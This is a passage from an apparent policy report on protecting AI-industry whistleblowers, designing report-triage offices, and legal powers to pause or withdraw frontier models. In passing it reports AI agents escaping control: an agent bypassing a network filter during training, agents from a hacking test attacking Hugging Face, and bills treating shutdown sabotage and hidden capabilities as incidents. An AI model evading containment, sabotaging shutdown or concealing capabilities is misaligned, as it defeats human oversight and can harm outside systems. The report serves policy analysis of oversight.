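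The main independent source of help is the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch. Its Contact Hub connects insiders with lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants towards the insiders' defence. According to Ganz and Koch, insiders can also use its Third Opinion service to ask independent experts a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The service suits the engineer's first question, but she should see a lawyer before she describes the network to anyone else outside the company, because a conversation with a nonprofit's expert may not count as a protected disclosure.

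Next she has to choose between reporting internally and externally. Her manager could postpone the test the same day, and a government office is unlikely to act that fast. AIWI has documented six cases of named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies, and all six people tried internal channels first. But raising the problem internally also shows the company that she knows about it. If the authorities receive an anonymous report about the same server a week later, her manager will probably guess who wrote it. S. 1792 could make this worse if Congress passed it as written, because its "failure to respond" wording would encourage her to give the company a chance to respond first. An insider who fears retaliation and can't rely on her manager may do better to report externally at once, if her lawyer thinks the law covers it.

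An insider should write and send her report from her own device on a private network, because her employer may be able to read anything on its devices or network. To be useful, the report should cover what could happen and when, how she knows, and which records would confirm it. It should also include roughly how many people know the same facts, so the officials who receive it can judge how easily the company could identify her.

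### Companies' own lines

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update anyone who files a report every month and normally share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded the law, warned that covering contractors too could require additional reporting channels.

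These lines vary greatly in quality. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' policies out of 10 in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Scores also varied widely within companies. OpenAI got 10 for making its policy accessible but 3 for the range of people it covered, while Anthropic got 0 and 10 on the same two measures.

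Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI told the institute's company survey they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private. Anthropic was about to publish its policy in December 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI still listed only OpenAI's policy as public in June 2026, though its list may have been out of date. No company on that list published the number or outcomes of the reports its line received.

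OpenAI's reporting line runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the "Raising Concerns Policy" in OpenAI's safety framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern such a line, independently of executives and lawyers. That would help the engineer if her manager's superiors also wanted the test to go ahead.

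Staff may stay silent even when the line is well designed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that everyone at a company can gain when it launches a model or its value rises, so an employee who delays a launch may cost her colleagues money. It suggests anonymous surveys and private interviews, where staff can mention a concern without starting a formal case.

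### The public portals

In November 2025, the AI Office opened the first official channel designed for AI insiders. People with a professional connection to a provider can report in any EU language and attach documents. They can remain anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office also runs a complaints tool for the general public, which requires people to identify themselves, so an insider who uses it by mistake gives up her anonymity.

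According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports to the channel and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. They also advise people on whether the channel suits their case and refer other cases to national authorities. AIWI, which helped draft the channel's policies and so is not a disinterested judge, considers the design promising but says it can't verify the protections in practice.

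The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These deadlines would suit a report that a company had falsified its safety documents, but they are too slow for the engineer, whose test could be over before the office acknowledged her report. The office may well act faster in an emergency, but its published deadlines don't require it to.

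The portal also accepts reports of activities that could endanger health or public trust, whether or not they breach the AI Act. The EU Directive protects only people who report breaches, so some people who report these activities may lack legal protection. Someone in California can also use the portal, but without the Directive's protection against retaliation.

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The alert named no company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Until the RAISE Act takes effect in January, her office must rely on laws about data security, hacking and fraud, and on its general civil powers. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About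 NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* told companies to expect internal concerns to reach her office "whether well-founded or not".

It is less clear who in New York can assess a technical report. The state had already invited reports when James announced a specialist AI unit two months later, on 17 November. The unit will provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). At the end of November the office was still hiring attorneys for it, as Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports.

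Neither the AI Office nor New York has published how many reports its portal has received from AI workers. The first official numbers may come from California, where SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from 2027.

### A timetable for the receiving office

An office that receives reports needs separate timetables for imminent and slower dangers. The following one is a suggestion.

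| Step | Who does it | If harm may be days away | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Intake officer | Within hours | 7 days |
| Judge urgency and plausibility | Two technical staff | Same day | 2 weeks |
| Check the central claim | Technical staff, with an outside specialist if needed | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| Investigate causes and responsibility | Lead investigator and a lawyer | After the danger has passed | 3 months |
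| Report back to the insider | Intake officer | After each decision | Monthly |
| Close the case | Senior official who did not investigate it | After a review of the response | 6 months |

The acknowledgement should carry a date and a case number. If the company later dismisses the engineer, it helps her prove that she reported before the dismissal. She would still have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal, which is hard if the company can plausibly say it never knew who sent it. Anonymity can therefore prevent retaliation but weaken a legal claim if the company retaliates anyway.

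Triage needs people who understand AI systems. A lawyer might set aside the engineer's report because nobody has yet been hurt and it mentions no statute. A tester would see that an official could check the server, date and type of agent named in the report.

The office should also compare each new report with old ones, including those it rejected. After the death of Joshua Dean, the second Boeing whistleblower to die, ten more Boeing employees came forward publicly. According to Wilson and colleagues, each had seen hazards, but they didn't know about one another and so couldn't show the wider pattern. If an AI office received one vague report about strange network traffic and another about a disabled monitor, the two together could justify an urgent call to the company.

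### How many investigators it takes

Even a good screening team will spend most of its time on false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an office receives 200 reports a year and 4 of them describe a serious danger. The screeners recognise 90 per cent of the serious reports and wrongly pass 10 per cent of the rest:

- serious reports passed on: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- other reports passed on: 196 × 0.1 = 19.6
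- total sent to investigation: about 23, of which fewer than 4 are real

If each investigation takes six staff-weeks, 23.2 investigations take about 139 staff-weeks. An investigator works 46 weeks a year, so the office needs three full-time investigators. The next table shows what happens when one or more of the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Sent to investigation | Serious dangers among them | Investigators needed |
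|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 23 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Screeners wrongly pass 20 per cent | 43 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Screeners miss nothing but wrongly pass 30 per cent | 63 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 400 reports, still 4 serious | 43 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 400 reports, 8 serious | 46 | 7.2 | 6.1 |

In the baseline case, the office misses a serious danger about once every two and a half years. It would need five more investigators to avoid this by screening reports more leniently. A cheaper remedy is to tell people why the office rejected their report and let them respond. Someone reporting a real danger can often supply the missing detail, and a two-way anonymous inbox makes this easy.

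Three investigators would cost $1.2 million a year at the $400,000 each assumed earlier for technical staff, which is about an eighth of what CAISI received for 2026. Screening 200 reports at a day each would take another person most of a year. This staffing is a small expense for a national government but a large one for a state office with a general portal, which is a reason for states to share a technical team.

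### Checking the claim without exposing the source

Removing a name does little to protect someone on a small team. Suppose 60 people at the engineer's company can see the network design, eight attended the meeting about the test and two objected to running it. A report that mentions only the server could have come from any of the 60. Describing the meeting as well narrows the suspects to eight, and repeating an objection narrows them to two.

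Companies can do this sort of comparison quickly. According to AIWI's summary of press reports, in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team compared news articles containing leaks with this material to find which employees had seen the leaked information. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm its case studies. But if such a tool exists, an official who quotes the engineer's report in a letter to her employer could expose her within minutes.

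The investigator should therefore never forward the original report or even paraphrase it closely. She can ask for the network plans of every test that quarter instead of the one in question, or look at the server during an inspection she had already scheduled. Sending the same request to several companies at once would hide the source even better. The intake officer should not pass on any details that could identify the engineer without the engineer's consent. The AI Office's consent rule is a good model, provided it covers identifying facts as well as names.

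These precautions take time. If the test starts tomorrow, a broad request for records may arrive too late, and a direct question about the server will reveal that the report came from one of a few people. The officer should explain this to the engineer and ask what she prefers. She may accept being identified, or suggest a document that many more people have seen. If she refuses and lives are at risk, the office will probably have to warn the company anyway. It should state this in its published policy, so that nobody sends a report relying on a promise of confidentiality that the office may break.

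The check can be simpler than in a fraud case, where investigators often have to reconstruct what happened years ago. An expert with access to the engineer's network could find out in an afternoon whether the server leads to the internet. A claim that a model would help a novice make a pathogen is much harder to verify, because it depends on a test that specialists may dispute. In that case, the investigator has to decide whether the danger is likely and serious enough to act on before anyone can be sure.

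### Feedback and closing the case

The engineer needs to hear whether the office confirmed her claim, what the company did and whether the danger remains. Officials can usually tell her this without revealing trade secrets or details about colleagues. Ganz and Koch argue that people decide against reporting mainly because they expect that nothing will happen.

If the company retaliates, her complaint about that should be handled separately, so that a dispute over her job doesn't delay work on the danger she reported. Retaliation cases can take years. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department spent nearly four years investigating the case of John Barnett, another Boeing whistleblower. Another three years passed before he gave his deposition, and he died before the case was over.

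Before closing a case, a senior official should check that somebody has fixed the problem or knowingly accepted the risk. A promise from the company is weak evidence of a repair, so in the engineer's case, a tester could try to reach the internet from inside the rebuilt network. If the office can't confirm the danger, it should keep the record to compare with later reports and tell her what evidence would reopen the case.

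### What other industries show

The best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Journalists and industry regulators also found many.

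Advocates of AI whistleblower laws often cite higher figures. Ganz and Koch credit whistleblowers with surfacing 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, and internal audits with 16.5 per cent. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) gives 43 per cent for whistleblowers and 19 per cent for professional auditors. Both pairs of figures are second-hand, and may include smaller frauds or tips from people outside the company. Dyck and colleagues' figure is more useful for large companies, and employees are still an important source by that measure.

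Employees often suffered for speaking up. Of those the 2010 study could name, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. AIWI's six named cases had mixed results. Three of the people founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company concerned. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed. AIWI says all six cases were followed by some change at the company. But AIWI chose them from more than 70 it had reviewed, and insiders whose reports led nowhere are less likely to become well known.

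This evidence supports the idea that insiders see things official monitors miss, which is probably at least as true of AI. It is a weaker guide to how many warnings of future harm would be correct. Accounting fraud has usually already happened when someone reports it, and a court can compare the books with the rules. But if the engineer's warning leads the company to fix the server, nobody will know whether the agents would have escaped. An AI office therefore can't judge the reports it receives only by whether harm followed. It should also count how often a check confirmed the facts and led to a repair.

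Surveys of AI staff are weaker evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The 82 per cent figure includes concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so it does not show that most AI workers are hiding dangers. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them.

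Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees but don't give its sample size. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels, which would be harder to prove than a dismissal. AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University that may provide better evidence, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

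### Whether to pay for reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its annual report for that year. Two years earlier, it had put total sanctions in cases based on whistleblowers' information at more than $6.3 billion. These figures don't show how many of the frauds the SEC would have found anyway.

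Dyck and colleagues offer better evidence that financial rewards encourage insiders to report fraud. In healthcare, people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The study found no sign that these rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

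Rewards can still attract a very large number of reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI office could handle such repeat senders by grouping their reports. Plausible but weak claims would take more work. In the triage example, if rewards doubled the number of reports without bringing in any more serious ones, the office would need 5.6 investigators instead of three. If the number of serious reports doubled too, another half an investigator would be enough to find twice as many dangers.

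AI insiders can sometimes use the SEC's whistleblower programme already, but only if the company has misled investors. If the company made no public promises about safety, they might have nothing to report. This route may become more useful if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, as both were planning to do in September.

New York City's council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of fines on AI companies that break the law, according to Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). If the test broke no law, the engineer would get nothing because there would be no fine to share. Even if there were a fine, the share may be too small. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a share at the SEC's rates would be $100,000 to $300,000, well below the roughly $557,000 that an Anthropic engineer earns in a typical year. Sharing fines also rewards people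 who wait to report a small problem until it has grown enough to draw a larger fine.

A public fund could instead pay a fixed award once technical staff had confirmed a serious danger, whether or not anyone had broken the law. It would pay more for early warnings than for late ones, and nothing to anyone who had deliberately caused the danger. Such a fund would be new for AI, so it would be sensible to start with modest awards and see how they affect the number and quality of reports.

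Compensation for a lost career should be separate from the award. Somebody who reports in good faith may lose her job whether or not she turns out to be right. Grants for legal costs and living expenses would help in either case without offering a windfall for a weak claim. AIWI already gives defence grants, but a nonprofit can't replace several years of an engineer's pay. A government that wants these reports could contribute to a fund for such grants and let an independent body decide who receives the money.

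## Giving authorities the power to act at critical points

An official who has confirmed an insider's warning still has to get the company to act on it. Many companies will fix a serious fault once somebody points it out, but a government that can only ask has no recourse when a company refuses or delays. As of December 2026, the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. California can fine a company but cannot halt its model, and Congress has passed no law that lets federal officials stop a model because it is dangerous.

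### Four moments, and what would help at each

An authority can ask a question, inspect, attach a condition, order a pause or order a withdrawal. Answering a question takes a company's staff a few hours, while a withdrawal may cost the company much of its income, so officials should start with the mildest power that would work.

| Critical point | Least intrusive power that would help | Most intrusive power that might be needed | Main difficulty |
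|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | A question about its size, its safeguards and what the model can reach | A pause until the safeguards work | Nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | A question about which models have which permissions | An order to stop a particular use or test | Officials may not know that the model exists |
| Release | A request for test results | A ban on release, or a withdrawal | Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded |
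| Hours after an incident | A demand that companies check and keep their logs | An order to shut the agents down | Nobody may know whose agents they are |

Officials have the most time to act at the start of a training run, but they also have the least evidence then. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would use the strongest power at this point. It would forbid companies to train systems using more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would have no fixed end, since its length would depend on how quickly the government hired staff and wrote the rules.

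A containment condition would be easier to justify, because things can go wrong during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A condition on internal use could also have helped in July. An official with the power to impose one could have let OpenAI resume its hacking evaluations only with its monitors running, which would have been a small burden on the company.

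How late authorities can act depends on how the company distributes the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access within minutes or limit the most dangerous functions to vetted customers. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it loses this control, so officials have to act beforehand.

In the hours after an incident, an authority may not know which developer to send a shutdown order to. By OpenAI's account, nobody knew from 13 to 20 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. In this case the mildest power, the power to demand information, would probably have been the most useful. If an authority had been able to require every frontier developer to compare its logs with Hugging Face's description and answer within a day, and had done so on 16 July, OpenAI would have had to look for the connection three days before it says it found it, though it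 might have missed it again.

### How to write the power

Suppose an engineer discovers that agents in a hacking test could reach the internet through a particular server. An official confirms this the evening before the test, but the company won't postpone it. The law then has to specify what danger justifies an order, how much evidence the official needs, who decides, how long the order lasts, when a court reviews it and when the power itself expires.

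*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out the most complete proposal for giving authorities this power. Senior officials in offices named by statute, advised by technical staff, could halt development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

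To uphold an order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of severe harm that is present or imminent. In American administrative law, substantial evidence is a fairly low standard. It means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough. The official could probably meet it on the facts, since she has the network plans. But the company would argue that agents on the open internet are more likely to cause embarrassment than severe harm, and a judge might agree.

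ARI would apply the same standard to a small safeguard and to a full recall. There is a good argument for varying it, because mistaken orders differ so much in cost. An order is worth making when

probability that the danger is real > cost of the order ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a potential harm would cost $1 billion and an order would certainly prevent it. If postponing one test for three days costs $1 million, the order is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 0.1 per cent. Withdrawing every product of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue for the same three days costs about $164 million, so the probability must exceed 16 per cent, even before counting the harm to customers. Both thresholds double if the order has an even chance of preventing the harm.

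A statute can't sensibly state such percentages, but it can use the usual legal standards of proof. Reasonable suspicion could be enough to ask a question or carry out an inspection, and substantial evidence could be enough to pause one activity briefly. A withdrawal lasting weeks should require clear and convincing evidence.

Choosing who should hold this power is harder. A minister answers to voters but may favour friends or punish critics. The head of a technical body understands the danger but may lack the standing to stop a large company. The law could require the minister to obtain a written finding from the technical body before signing an order, and to publish the finding once the danger has passed. That safeguard would currently be weak in the United States because the White House has so much control over CAISI.

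ARI also wants companies to state in their own safety frameworks when they would stop. This is attractive because a company can hardly call its own condition unreasonable. But the blueprint adds that development or deployment should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A regulator could then stop a company just by disagreeing with it, without the 72-hour limit on emergency orders. A drafter who adopts this rule should apply the same time limit and court review as for emergency orders.

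### Fixed thresholds or official judgement

A fixed threshold makes it harder for officials to target one company for political reasons, and it lets companies know what to expect. But legislators have to guess which facts will matter, and they can easily guess wrong, as the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) shows.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it applies only to incidents outside "structured testing" and to systems offered to other parties. The July attack that prompted the bill began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written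 would very likely not cover it.

Letting officials use their judgement allows them to act on a danger nobody foresaw, but companies then can't know what will get them stopped. ARI, which wants legislation and so has reason to stress the faults of the present arrangement, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. In July Rep. Ted Lieu also mentioned recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an article his office posted. A company stopped on unspecified criteria can't tell which test its model failed or what change would satisfy the government.

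The two methods work best at different stages. Thresholds can determine which companies the law covers and which events trigger the power, and officials can then choose the measure that fits. ARI's blueprint partly follows this approach. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained or begun training a model with 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would regularly review the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. A list of triggering events that includes any unauthorised access to an outside system would be safer than one that depends on a death toll, provided the early measures are mild.

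### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can start by demanding the technical documents a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines.

If a provider's answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for unusually deep access, including to model weights, source code and the computers that host the model, up to everything the provider's own employees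 can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can request measures to comply with the rules on matters such as documentation and copyright. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, on the sole condition that the step is necessary and appropriate. As written, the article therefore sets fewer conditions for requesting a recall than for requesting a safeguard, though a court would presumably expect strong reasons for a recall.

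Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

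In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act covers, and evidence that appears to show an infringement. The Commission therefore cannot order these measures against a dangerous model if its provider appears to have broken no rule, although neglecting a systemic risk may itself be an infringement.

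This route has fewer limits than ARI's. The regulation sets no maximum length for an interim order and does not require the Commission to seek court approval to keep it in force. A company could challenge the order in the EU courts, but would normally have to obey it in the meantime. It might also argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in a regulation about procedure, since Article 93 already lists the measures it can request, but no court has ruled on that argument.

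The larger weakness is that withdrawal and recall apply to models on the market, so they would not cover a research model that a company runs only on its own network.

### What Brussels has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the office. In one set of requests, the office asked about security, external testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

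The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request for some other AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models, however, must answer under Article 91 and can be fined under Article 101 if they don't.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

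Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon in November that all the companies had answered the August questions about safety and that her staff were still analysing the replies. On 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said investigations were a possible next step.

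The questions of 6 November came 108 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion and 96 days after the Commission's powers took effect. That pace is reasonable for building a case that could end in a large fine, but far too slow for containing an incident. The Commission has not yet shown publicly that it can use its emergency route within hours or days.

### California and Washington

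California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. A company that expected to earn more than the fine by releasing a model on time could treat it as a cost of doing business. A prosecutor could raise the total only by proving many violations.

SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a test or a release. The attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction under California's general law on unfair business practices, but would have to show that the company's conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Proving this takes time, and a judge may hesitate to stop a technical project without a statute that defines when to do so.

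The federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, rules out mandatory licensing before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still give journalists and investors a public standard for judging the six companies.

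The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal powers but a different purpose. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can demand documents and enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It could punish a company that misled customers about safety, but it would struggle to use that ban against a dangerous experiment if the company had made no promises about it.

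In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's off-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews, Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the dangers of superintelligence. Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay. Paul was right that an open-ended duty could catch harmless software. Even without that flaw, the bill would have left the switch with the companies, so it would have given the government no power to stop a model.

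### Proposals for a federal emergency power

Several other proposals would give the government such a power. They differ most in what triggers an order and in whether a judge acts before or after it.

| Proposal | What would allow an order | Who would decide | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials in named offices | Lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
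| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | A Cabinet secretary | Quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Must first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge decides beforehand |

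Unlike Kennedy's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, concealing a capability from monitoring would also count as an incident, so officials would not always have to wait for deaths before acting.

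The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would therefore create a new power and also forbid the kind of informal blocking that ARI describes, at least when officials cite such a risk as their reason. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as export control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the power would apply only at a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or comparable damage.

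Anthropic's draft has the same weakness and a slower procedure. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a critical article based on Politico's reporting, says that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Requiring a judge to act first protects strongly against political abuse, but a judge needs evidence and time, and in the engineer's case the test begins in the morning. ARI's approach suits that case better because a short order comes first and a judge acts afterwards.

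In contrast to all of these, OpenAI's blueprint would leave release decisions to companies, which would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain their responses. It would pressure companies in other ways, by keeping them liable for severe harm and barring federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, reviewed each provision of the blueprint. She finds that the required evaluation would constrain companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with every release. The blueprint also relies on measuring loss of control and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, but there is no agreed way to measure either. Liability is meant to enforce the other duties, but the blueprint states it only as a single principle. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal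 system worked, neither would protect the public.

Her criticism of the missing measurements applies equally to the proposals that include emergency powers. An official who can halt a model for loss of control also needs a way to recognise loss of control. This is easier after an agent has broken into another company than before a model is released, which is a reason to start with powers over incidents and tests.

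None of these proposals is close to becoming law. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another, the SAFE AI Act, which would include "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Lieu wants his own bill passed before the new Congress meets in January. Both parties have shown interest, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

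### Is monitoring enough without power?

Supporters of binding powers argue that information makes people safer only if somebody acts on it, and that a government that funds testing without such powers could see a disaster coming and be unable to prevent it. If UK AISI had concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that the model was too dangerous to release, it could only have said so. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August likewise had to rely on the company to comply.

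Giving an authority the power to act can also improve its monitoring. A company answers a question more carefully if a false answer can cost it 3 per cent of its turnover. All the companies replied to the Commission's August questions on safety, although some might have replied without the threat of a penalty.

Information alone is sometimes enough to get a problem fixed. A company that learns of a flaw usually has its own reasons to fix it, and publicity can frighten customers and investors. Also, if a finding could lead directly to a ban, companies might share less and put less effort into finding problems in their own models.

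The first objection to emergency powers is that officials could use them in error. UK AISI's and OpenAI's tests of Astra gave conflicting results, and an official with a few days to decide would have had to choose between them. A mistaken withdrawal could take a tool away from hospitals, or from the security staff who use it to find flaws before attackers do.

The risk of political abuse is a stronger objection, because the government's contract dispute with Anthropic and the White House's treatment of CAISI are recent evidence of it. A president with the legal power to halt models could threaten a company whose chief executive had criticised him. Even an order that a court cancelled after 72 hours might ruin a product launch.

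Opponents also fear that the United States would lose its technical lead, since an American order does not bind Chinese developers. This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but a much weaker objection to short orders. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, and a 72-hour stop would have taken up about 4 per cent of that time.

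The risk of abuse is the hardest objection to answer, but refusing to legislate doesn't remove it. If ARI is right about the blocked releases, the federal government already restricts models without publishing criteria, setting a time limit or holding a hearing. A narrow statute that replaced this practice would give companies more protection than they have now. It would be wise to begin with questions, inspections and short pauses of particular tests, and to reserve withdrawal for cases with strong evidence and a judge's approval.

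### What an order would have added to the companies' pauses

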